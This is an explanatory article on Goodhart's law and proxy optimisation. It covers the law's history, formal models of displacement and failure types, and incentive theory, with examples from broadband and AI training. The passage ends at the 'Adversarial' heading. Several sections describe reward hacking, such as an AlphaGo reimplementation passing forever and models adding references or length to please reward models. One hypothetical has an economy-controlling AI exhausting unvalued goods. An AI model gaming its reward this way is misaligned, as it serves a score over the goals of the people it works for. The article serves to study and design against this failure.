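# Goodhart's law in networked and AI systems: how optimising a proxy fails, and how to design against it

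## What is a proxy, and what does Goodhart's law say about optimising one?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic that tracks something people care about tends to track it less well once people use the statistic to guide their decisions. Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, made the observation in 1975 as a half-serious remark about central banking. Other writers have since applied it to education, health care, policing and the training of AI systems.

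Providers sell home broadband by download speed, in megabits per second. Speed is a proxy for what buyers want, which is video calls that do not break up, some privacy, and a connection that stays up on weekday evenings. Speed matters because a very slow line cannot carry a video call. But a fast line may still go down twice a week or deliver data too late for a conversation, and buyers cannot tell from the advertised speed what the provider records about them.

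### Goals, proxies and the gap between them

The *goal* is what the buyer wants. Download speed is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal. Proxies are common. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe a website that counts clicks to learn what its users like, and officials who count arrests to learn about crime.

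*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts this into symbols. For each possible state of a system, G measures how well the state serves the goal, and M is its score on the proxy. The person in charge knows too little to act on G and so acts on M. The *discrepancy* is M minus G. For broadband, it rises when something increases the advertised speed without improving the service, and falls when something improves the service without increasing the advertised speed.

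A discrepancy between a proxy and its target causes trouble only when it varies enough between options to reorder them. If every provider overstated its speed by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and a buyer who took the fastest offer would choose just as well as before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI training, similarly counts a training signal as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective would rank the outputs.

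People still have good reasons to use proxies. A number can correct a faulty intuition or settle a question between people who do not trust each other, and nobody can run a large organisation without some simplification. Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, an essay mostly about how metrics fail, grants that the world seems to have improved overall wherever metrics spread.

How much the discrepancy matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly a process selects or acts for high values of the proxy. A buyer who searches two hundred offers for the fastest puts much more pressure on speed than one who rules out only the slowest third. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, expresses this pressure as the share α of options that survive a cut on M, with a smaller share meaning stronger pressure.

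A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for outright collapse of the link, but the link can become much less useful well before that. *Overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy past the point where the goal does best. *Displacement* is the decline of an unmeasured value because effort or money has moved to the measured one, as when a provider funds extra speed from its repair budget and outages become more common.

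### From a footnote to a law

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists were arguing over whether anyone could predict the demand for money, the amount that households and firms choose to hold at given incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) describes what happened next in his memoir, *Whither Now?*. Research at the Bank, published in 1970, found a fairly stable relation both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for ending its direct limits on lending by the main banks, because interest rates alone could control money growth if the relation held. The new system began in 1971. Over the next two years, lending and £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down.

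Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the change of regime itself, whereas critics blamed loose monetary policy. Banks now competed for deposits, and offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back. That raised £M3 without any increase in spending. The relation for M1, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, stayed stable through the same years, which supports his reading. In other developed countries, too, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. But an oil shock and a property crash in those years would have strained many economic relations anyway. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia-style entry written in the first person as Goodhart, calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" and says it rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

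Goodhart stated the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the papers the following year, lists his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to it. In the original wording, any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In the 1997 memoir, Goodhart dropped "tend to" and wrote that any regularity on which a government seeks to rely for control "will collapse".

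The American psychologist Donald Campbell may have identified the problem before Goodhart. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), later reprinted as Campbell (2011), at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney meeting. In that paper, he wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A 1971 draft, published as *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991), already contains part of this idea. It argues that the more weight government gives to opinion surveys, the more the surveys need safeguards against deliberate bias. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence, while Manheim (2020),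 in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, states that Campbell noticed the problem first and that Goodhart came to it independently.

Campbell was thinking of people with something to gain. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell thought test scores might well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the aim of the teaching. He also noted that people trusted Chicago's census more than its vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few. He thought they were right to, because jobs and power had long depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until recently. He described his evidence, fairly, as "predominantly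 anecdotal".

The sentence most people now know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, drawing on a chapter about accountability that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

The popular version is much stronger than what Goodhart said in 1975. It drops his hedge "tend to", and it concerns the quality of a measure rather than a statistical relation between two quantities. It also applies to anyone with a target, not just governments steering an economy. Finally, it treats a measure as either a target or not, whereas Goodhart's "pressure" and Campbell's "the more" both allow for degrees. For broadband, the popular version implies that speed became a bad guide to service as soon as providers began to compete on it,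 while the 1975 version implies that the link between speed and service is likely to weaken by some unspecified amount.

Other restatements make weaker or stronger claims than these two. *Notes on Targeting* (2023), an economist's note on performance targets in health and education, makes the weaker general claim that when someone targets a variable, its relationship with other variables changes. This is easier to defend, since a relationship can change without becoming useless, but it rules out much less. Researchers at the University of Bonn (2023) make the stronger claim that a fundamental principle of information or control is at work wherever people use proxies. Goodhart's observations from the early 1970s cannot support so broad a claim, which needs other evidence.

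### Choosing among options, and acting on the score

There are two ways to get a high score on a proxy, and one is to choose among things that already exist. Suppose three providers offer services worth 7, 6 and 3 to a buyer, and their advertised speeds, put on the same scale, are 7, 10 and 4. If the buyer picks the highest advertised speed, they get the service worth 6, which is better than the 5.3 average of a random pick but worse than the best one, worth 7. That provider won partly because its service is good and partly because its advertised speed overstates the service's worth by the most. The choice changes nothing about the providers. Manheim and Garrabrant model this kind of *selection* as a threshold, where the selector keeps only the states whose proxy value M is at least c.

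The other way is to *intervene*, which means acting to raise the score. The middle provider might send speed-test traffic over its best link and raise its score from 10 to 14, while its service is still worth 6. The old relation between speed and service no longer predicts the service's value, because the provider has changed the process that produced that relation. Intervention can also work as intended. A provider that replaces its worn-out cables may well improve both speed and call quality.

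The Ribbonfarm essay makes the same point with two consecutive university statistics courses. Grades in the first course, together with a survey of how much students like the subject, would predict grades in the second quite well, and someone who only wants a forecast can ignore what causes what. Someone who wants to raise grades in the second course has to consider causes, because better teaching and more generous marking would produce the same high grades in the first course, but only better teaching would leave students better prepared for the second.

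Often the person who intervenes did not choose the proxy. The University of Bonn researchers recount that the French colonial government of Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, as proof that the rat was dead. Soon people saw live rats without tails, presumably left to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. Manheim and Garrabrant sort all such failures into four mechanisms, two of which require only selection.

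### How AI systems are optimised

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it until some measure of error, computed on examples, is as low as possible. As Thomas and Uminsky point out, this makes a measure the target by definition. The examples can also record only a proxy for what the model is meant to predict. Thomas and Uminsky cite work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer on medical records, in which accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of a future stroke, although none of them makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed which patients had received a billing code for stroke. Patients get that code only if they see a doctor and have the tests, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

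Much of the later training of chatbots and AI agents uses *reinforcement learning*. A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions or outputs; a chatbot's policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In training, the system produces an output, a scoring procedure returns a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These steps repeat many times. The reward is the proxy, and the algorithm adjusts the policy using only the reward. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that learned to pass forever when passing was an allowed move. Getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

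A program can check who won a game of Go, but no simple program can check whether an explanation is helpful, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to do the scoring. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. The reward model then learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual set-up, the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that about 73 per cent of judgements should favour the higher-scoring answer. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists two other sources of reward: automatic checks, such as programs that verify an answer, and labels written by AI systems. A reward model's scores can differ from what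 the developer wants because people's judgements reflect the developer's aim imperfectly and because the model predicts those judgements imperfectly.

A developer can also optimise against a reward model without further training, by sampling many answers to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called *best-of-N* sampling, only selects among answers the policy already produces, and its returns diminish quickly. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, if scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected gain in the proxy score grows in proportion to √(2 ln N) when N is large. By that formula, going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the gain by only about 41 per cent. Reinforcement learning can raise the score further because it changes which answers the policy produces.

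Developers commonly measure how far training has moved a policy with *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To calculate it, they divide each possible answer's new probability by its old one, take the logarithm of the result, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. If a policy at first gives two answers equal chances and training shifts them to 90 and 10 per cent, the KL divergence is about 0.37; at 99 and 1 per cent it is about 0.64; with no change it is zero. Developers often subtract a multiple of this number from the reward during training, so that a move away from the starting policy is favoured only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the policy's answers have become better or worse.

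## Why does optimising what is measured reduce what is not?

A broadband provider has limited money to spend on speed and repairs, and buyers compare only speed. When the provider takes money from its repair budget to increase speed, outages follow, even if nobody at the company wants them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of loss mathematically. The paper describes a person setting a robot's objective, but the model applies to anything that pursues a score. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that someone values. The goal G rises whenever any attribute rises. Raising any attribute also uses more of a fixed supply of resources, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy M includes only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and rises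 with each of them. The optimiser moves through states that stay within the resource limit, by any route that brings M as close as possible to its highest possible value.

### Two attributes and one budget

As an illustration, imagine a provider with two attributes, speed s and reliability p, neither of which can fall below zero. Its budget allows any combination with s² + p² ≤ 100, and its service is worth G = s + p to a buyer. The proxy is speed alone. The provider starts at a speed of 2, then moves money from repairs to speed, always spending the whole budget:

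| Speed | Reliability | Value to the buyer | Reliability lost per extra unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| 9.8 | 2 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | grows without limit |

At the start, an extra unit of speed lowers reliability by only a fifth of a unit, so buyers gain. The loss grows as speed takes up more of the budget, and at a speed of 7.07 each extra unit lowers reliability by a full unit. Beyond that point, buyers lose more than they gain from each increase in speed. The provider's score still rises, so a provider that looks only at speed has no reason to stop. Buyers remain better off than at the start until speed passes 9.8, and at the maximum speed of 10, reliability is at its lowest.

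Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the turning point using *sensitivity*, which is how much G rises for a small increase in an attribute, divided by how much the cost rises. In the broadband example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for speed and 1/(2p) for reliability. These are 0.25 and 0.05 at the start, so a little money raises G about five times as much when the provider spends it on speed. The two sensitivities are equal when G peaks. Optimising an incomplete proxy can therefore raise G for a while, as long as the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity.

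### Where the omitted attributes end up

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it includes. If the optimiser settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimiser has reached the highest proxy score its resources allow while some omitted attribute, say reliability, is still above its minimum. Lowering reliability slightly leaves the score unchanged and frees some resources. Using those resources to increase speed, which the proxy does measure, raises the score. The original score was therefore not the highest possible, which contradicts the assumption.

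This argument requires only that reliability uses resources and adds nothing to the score. The optimiser need not be hostile to reliability. The philosopher Neth (2026) notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof also assumes nothing about the goal, so it covers even a proxy made from something nobody values in itself, which a designer chose because it used to correlate with something valuable. The theorem therefore describes where resources go and does not show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept this and say that the final state may not even be bad.

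They show how this can do harm with an invented recommender system, a program that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. G is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The system begins with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and quality in the proxy.

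As the system optimises this proxy, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell repeated the calculation for every possible pair of attributes, and total value eventually dropped below its starting point each time. If the proxy is the sum of any two attributes and the floors are at zero, the system ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, whereas 5 of all four would give 20. These results follow from assumptions about a made-up feed and don't show that any real platform behaves this way.

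### How large the loss can be

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main one is that, for every value u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u form a *compact* set, which here means a closed region that does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world either breaks the resource constraint or makes the world worth less than u. This condition does not take the floors into account. If it holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any u and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually brings G down to u or below. If it fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this cannot be guaranteed.

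The proof extends the earlier one. Among feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. If the floor is low enough, lowering the omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to increase an included one. The new state has a higher score, so it must be worth less than u. An optimiser that keeps approaching the maximum score therefore eventually reaches only states worth less than u.

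The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls steadily towards zero as the attribute grows. Their proof assumes that value and cost are both sums of separate terms and that the cost of an extra unit never approaches zero.

In the broadband example, the damage stops at a value of 10 because reliability cannot go below zero. An example from Neth shows the effect of a lower floor. Two attributes, x and y, must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The goal is x + y and the proxy is x. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If neither attribute can go below zero, optimising the proxy gives x of about 4.25 and y of 0. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to about 4.32 and the total would be about −5.7. Lowering the floor further adds almost nothing to x and can make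 the total arbitrarily low.

Neth objects to using Theorem 2 as a general account of when proxies fail for two reasons. First, the theorem depends heavily on the floor. With floors at zero, someone who starts the same example with 2 of each, worth 4, finishes at 4.25, so they gain from optimising the wrong thing. Second, the compactness condition rules out any goal that has a worst possible outcome. If nothing can be worth less than zero, the set of states worth at least zero includes every feasible state. Without the floors, that set extends downwards without limit, so it is not compact. But displacement can still happen when there is a limit on how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The optimiser ends in the same corner as before, and that corner is still worse than the middle.

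Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The broadband provider meets the condition, because it starts at 11.8 and no service without reliability is worth more than 10. Since s + p is above 10 whenever the provider spends its whole budget and supplies some of each, maximising speed from any such start ends in a loss. A wasteful provider that starts with 3 of each, worth 6, does not meet the condition, because its buyers would gain even if it ended up with no reliability.

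Actual Balance is easier to apply than Theorem 2 because it needs only a ranking of states, not a numerical value for each. A designer can ask whether any speed would make up for the worst possible reliability. Neth also measures the loss from maximising speed in two ways. It leaves buyers 14.1 − 10 = 4.1 worse off than they would be with the best affordable service, and 1.8 worse off than they were with the service they had at the start. The larger figure is also the most it would be worth giving up to find out what buyers really want and optimise that.

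None of these results shows how quickly optimisation reduces what is not measured. They describe where continued optimisation leads, and a provider that stops at a speed of 6 avoids the problem.

Including every attribute in the proxy ensures that reliability has some weight, but the weight can still be too small. If the broadband provider maximised 3s + p, it would end with a speed of 9.5, reliability of 3.2 and a value of 12.6, which is better than 10 but well short of 14.1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad such a proxy can be when the possible states are bounded. The answer depends on the efficient states, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead a powerful enough optimiser to a result worth η or less if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less.

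Their example is an AI system that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customers' satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them. The theorem shows only that such objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't estimate how often training would produce one. An objective that rises with every attribute does at least rule out waste, because the optimiser always moves towards an efficient state.

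### Workers with several tasks

Economists had already found the same problem when people do the optimising. Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond to a bonus. Standard theory could not account for this, because it held that employers should reward measured output and hold back only to protect workers from the risk of bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that a bonus affects what workers attend to as well as how hard they work. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to work harder, but also a reason to teach the basic skills in the test at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

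In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, good advice or care over details. The result depends mainly on three assumptions: the contractor finds an hour spent on finishing on time exactly as tiring as an hour spent on the unmeasured qualities, he will work a certain number of hours without any bonus, and what he produces is worthless if he takes no care at all.

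Suppose the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time. Every hour that the contractor moves from care to speed raises his pay and is no extra work for him, so he moves them all and the job is worthless. Any bonus, however small, has this effect. With a fixed fee, he has no reason to prefer one kind of effort to the other and is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus in proportion to measured performance, the best one therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Contracts for home remodelling seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

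The all-or-nothing result depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes. When they are not, a weak bonus can be better than either none or a strong one. For a worker who does not mind risk and who does some of each task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus comes down to

a = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose that both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit. If nothing is displaced, the best bonus is 1. If each unit of test preparation displaces 0.6 units of other teaching, it is 0.4. If the displaced work is worth enough, the formula gives a negative number, and the employer would do best to penalise the measured task. A noisy measure and a worker who dislikes risk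 both bring the best bonus closer to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from fast food. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee can face strong incentives to sell because she also owns the restaurant's long-term value and will not run it down, whereas a salaried manager with the same incentives might. This pattern fits their model, but it is weaker support than an experiment that changed the bonus and then measured both the work it rewarded and the work it did not.

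Another option under the model is to change the jobs instead of the pay. If one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches reasoning and writing, the school can reward the first for test scores without drawing effort away from reasoning and writing. A fixed wage works only if people willingly do some of the unmeasured work, which the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model never does.

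### When people adopt the metric as their value

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus changes what workers do but not what they care about. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes cases in which the metric changes what people care about. One couple took a long European holiday with a friend and wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it did not involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target, though nobody was paying them to walk. They had limited time each evening and used it for steps, the only part of the holiday that was measured.

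Nguyen's definition of *value capture* has three parts. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simpler, explicit version of those values, often a number. That version then dominates their decisions in the area concerned, and they do not adapt it to their own circumstances. Someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier and then changes the target is using a proxy without being captured by it. People can be captured without noticing. A scholar may sincerely say she values truth and understanding while judging each of her articles by its citations.

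Nguyen's main case comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, they had different missions, and some focused on serving local communities that had few lawyers. The ranking formula gave no credit for this, so schools that kept such missions fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants. Most eventually gave the missions up. Nguyen attributes the schools' behaviour to ordinary incentives, but many applicants seemed to care about the rank itself and assumed they should go to the highest-ranked school that would have them. It is hard to say how many were captured, because employers also look at the rankings, which gives ambitious applicants good reason to follow them. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a cleaner example because no concrete reward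 depended on a country's position. The committee behind the index published it with a long report on its limitations, and governments still worked to improve their positions.

Capture makes displacement harder to notice. The homeowner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example still wants careful work and will be unhappy with a careless job, but a captured person no longer judges by the value being lost and so may see nothing wrong.

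Nguyen also explains why metrics tend to leave out the same kinds of thing. Large institutions need numbers that mean the same everywhere and that distant officials can add up. In an example Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, people in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only people who knew the area could judge its size. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a central office, but it doesn't show how many people the land can feed.

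The same pressure applies when a group chooses its own targets. In a lightly fictionalised example from Nguyen's university, humanities staff resisting budget cuts agreed to press for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to press for creative work too, but nobody had a way to track creativity over several years.

Neth argues that displacement explains why value capture is often bad, since a person who maximises a simplified value will eventually lose the parts that it leaves out. Nguyen objects instead that ready-made values tend to fit people badly, and that someone who adopts them unchanged gives up the chance to adjust them. Nguyen was miserable as a rock climber while trying to move up the standard difficulty scale, and happy after switching to elegant climbs. On this view, capture has a drawback even for someone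 whose metric is fairly good. Nguyen grants that the drawback is sometimes worth accepting, since a step counter gets people to walk, and large joint efforts such as cutting carbon emissions need a target that everyone understands in the same way.

### When there is no trade-off

All of these accounts depend on a shared limit. If there is no limit, or it has not yet been reached, the measured attribute can rise without reducing the others. Suppose the broadband provider starts with a speed of 2 and reliability of 5, which together use 29 of the 100 units in its budget. It can raise speed to 8.7 without reducing reliability, and the value to buyers rises from 7 to 13.7. It has to give up reliability only if it raises speed further.

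The shared resource need not be money, so the limit can be hard to see. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, imagine a company that gives employees time slots for the water cooler. This shortens the queue, but it also shortens the informal conversations employees had while waiting, which may damage cooperation between them. The company could not reduce the waiting without reducing the conversations because both took up the same minutes.

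Some attributes help each other. A teacher who has prepared a clear lesson on grammar may find it easier to teach good writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, d is then negative, because more effort on measured work brings more effort on unmeasured work. This favours strong incentives. If each unit of test preparation adds 0.2 units of other teaching, the best bonus is 1.2, higher than it would be if the unmeasured work did not exist.

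A link to a measured attribute protects an omitted one only while the link lasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and existential risk from AI, applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an AI that controls the economy and values only some of the goods that people consume. Anything else that uses up resources falls to its minimum, which could include fresh water or breathable air. If the valued and unvalued goods come as a single product, however, the AI cannot cut one without losing the other. This protects people until someone, or the AI itself, finds a way to separate the goods.

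A correlation in past data does not show that improving one attribute improves the other. Fast providers may be more reliable than slow ones on average because rich companies can afford more of both. But within any one company's budget, money spent on speed can't be spent on reliability.

Displacement can also occur without doing harm. In another of Neth's examples, x + y cannot exceed 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy reduces x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 predicts. But each unit of x lost allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the state that maximises the proxy also maximises the goal.

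## By what mechanisms does a proxy come apart from its goal?

Displacement happens when a proxy leaves out part of the goal and resources can move away from that part. Proxies can also fail without any resources moving. For example, a buyer who cares only about speed makes a mistake if she picks a provider because of one lucky speed test. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the failures of proxies into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later built simple models of these types and divided most of them into subtypes.

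### Regressional: selecting for luck as well as value

Selecting for a high proxy score means selecting partly for the goal and partly for the discrepancy between proxy and goal. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and the noise is normally distributed. An option can have a high M because it is good or because it was lucky, but usually both contribute.

Suppose that G and the noise are independent and that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The expected worth of an option is then its score multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from G:

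expected G = M × 1/(1 + 1) = M/2

An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected worth of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, noise. About 95 per cent of options with that score are worth between 0.6 and 3.4. If the noise had a variance of 3, the same score would imply an expected worth of only 1.

A buyer who runs one speed test on each of 200 connections and picks the fastest will probably find it slower in daily use than in the test, because the fastest test is more likely than most to have run at a quiet moment. Similarly, a developer who trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on a short exam should expect it to do worse on new questions.

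Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects and say that nobody can avoid it, because no proxy is exact. It is also the mildest. In the example, an option that scores 6 has an expected worth of 3, but the highest-scoring option still has the highest expected worth, although this can change if the noise is heavy-tailed.

Someone who knows how the errors are distributed can avoid the disappointment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, recommend a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with knowledge of which values are typical. Halving every score, as above, is a Bayes estimate that leaves the ranking unchanged, but in other cases the correction changes which option ranks first. Suppose that true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that every score is wrong by exactly 10, upwards or downwards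 with equal odds. One option scores 10.3 and another −7.5. The first is almost certainly worth 0.3, because the alternative, 20.3, is extremely unlikely. By the same reasoning the second is worth 2.5, so it is the better option despite its much lower score. However, Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and their accuracy depends on the assumptions behind them.

Garrabrant recommends dealing with regressional effects by still choosing the option with the highest score, looking for proxies that correlate more closely with the goal, and using a second measure with independent errors to estimate the chosen option's true value.

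### Extremal: leaving the range where the relation held

People learn how a proxy relates to a goal from ordinary cases, but strong optimisation produces unusual cases where the relation may be different. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons why it may differ.

The first mechanism is *model insufficiency*, in which the relation people learned was a simplification that worked well enough in the range they had seen. Suppose that raising the speed s of an old copper line makes it more prone to errors, so that the service is worth s − 0.02s². At speeds of 2 and 5, the errors subtract only 0.08 and 0.5, so an engineer could easily miss them and conclude that value equals speed. The service is in fact worth most at a speed of 25, and at 40 the errors subtract 32, so a line she expects to be worth 40 is worth 8.

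With a *change of regime*, the learned relation can be exactly right up to some boundary and fail beyond it, where a different relation applies. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, G equals M + x when M is at or below a threshold a, and M + y when it is above. A video call has such a boundary. Sending more data per second sharpens the picture until the sender reaches the capacity of the link, after which packets queue or get lost and the call breaks up. Better statistics would have helped the engineer with the copper lines, because her data faintly showed the curve, but no amount of data from a half-empty link shows what happens when the link is full.

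In a geometrical example from Garrabrant, a proxy M and a goal G are correlated, but a limit on which options are possible forces G down when M is very high. Both are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, except that options with M² + G² above 25 are impossible. Someone draws options at random and keeps the one with the highest M. When the best M so far is 3, G is about 2.4 on average, and more searching improves both. With enough draws, the search reaches the boundary. G can then be at most 2.2 when M is 4.5, at most 1 when M is 4.9, and only 0 when M is 5, its highest possible value. The correlation across all options is still close to 0.8 because options this extreme are so rare.

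An AI developer could run into the same problem with a reward model. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it explained more. The reward model might learn to score longer answers higher, which is roughly right in that range, but training against it might produce 5,000-word answers that nobody wants to read.

Demski and Garrabrant find extremal failures especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of them. Careful reasoning about uncertainty helps in principle, but they doubt that anyone's prior beliefs can anticipate the flaws in a proposal that a search has optimised to look good by those beliefs. Garrabrant advises choosing an option with a proxy score that is high but not far outside the range in which people learned the relation between proxy and goal. Quantilisers are one formal way to do this.

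### Causal: acting on the wrong thing

In causal failure, a person acts to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who notices that umbrellas and rain go together and carries an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever acts on the proxy the *regulator* and describe three places where the regulator can intervene.

One mechanism is a *shared cause* of the proxy and the goal. Suppose ageing local exchanges make some broadband lines both slow and unreliable, and the provider fits every exchange with the best equipment. Speed and reliability both improve. But because the exchanges no longer differ, any remaining differences in speed have other causes, and a fast line is no longer a sign of a reliable one. Further work on speed may do nothing for reliability. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in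 general test-taking skills. Marks rise on two different tests, but the marks on one become a worse guide to the marks on the other.

The regulator can also act on an *intermediary*, a step between the goal and the proxy. Many modems set their data rate according to how clean the line is, so a line in good condition gets a high rate and therefore a fast speed test. If the provider fixes every modem at the top rate, test results improve on both good and bad lines and can no longer be used to tell them apart. In the model this does not harm the goal, but in practice a noisy line run too fast may start to drop out.

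Finally, the regulator can change *the metric itself*, as a provider does when it edits its test results or sends the test traffic over its best link.

Suppose answers with references tend to be more accurate because careful writers check their facts and cite their sources. If developers reward references, training may produce a model that adds references to unreliable answers without making them more accurate.

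Causal failure can occur even when the optimiser understands the system. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who understands perfectly how wind speed varies across a region and builds windmills in the best places. Enough windmills in one area slow the wind there, so the original measurements no longer apply.

This kind of failure disappears if people only choose among existing options without changing them. A mistaken view of causes can still make selection worse. If fast providers are more reliable only because rich companies can afford both speed and repairs, then speed doesn't predict reliability among equally rich companies. Garrabrant recommends choosing by score among existing options where possible, and otherwise checking that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy.

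### Adversarial: other people respond

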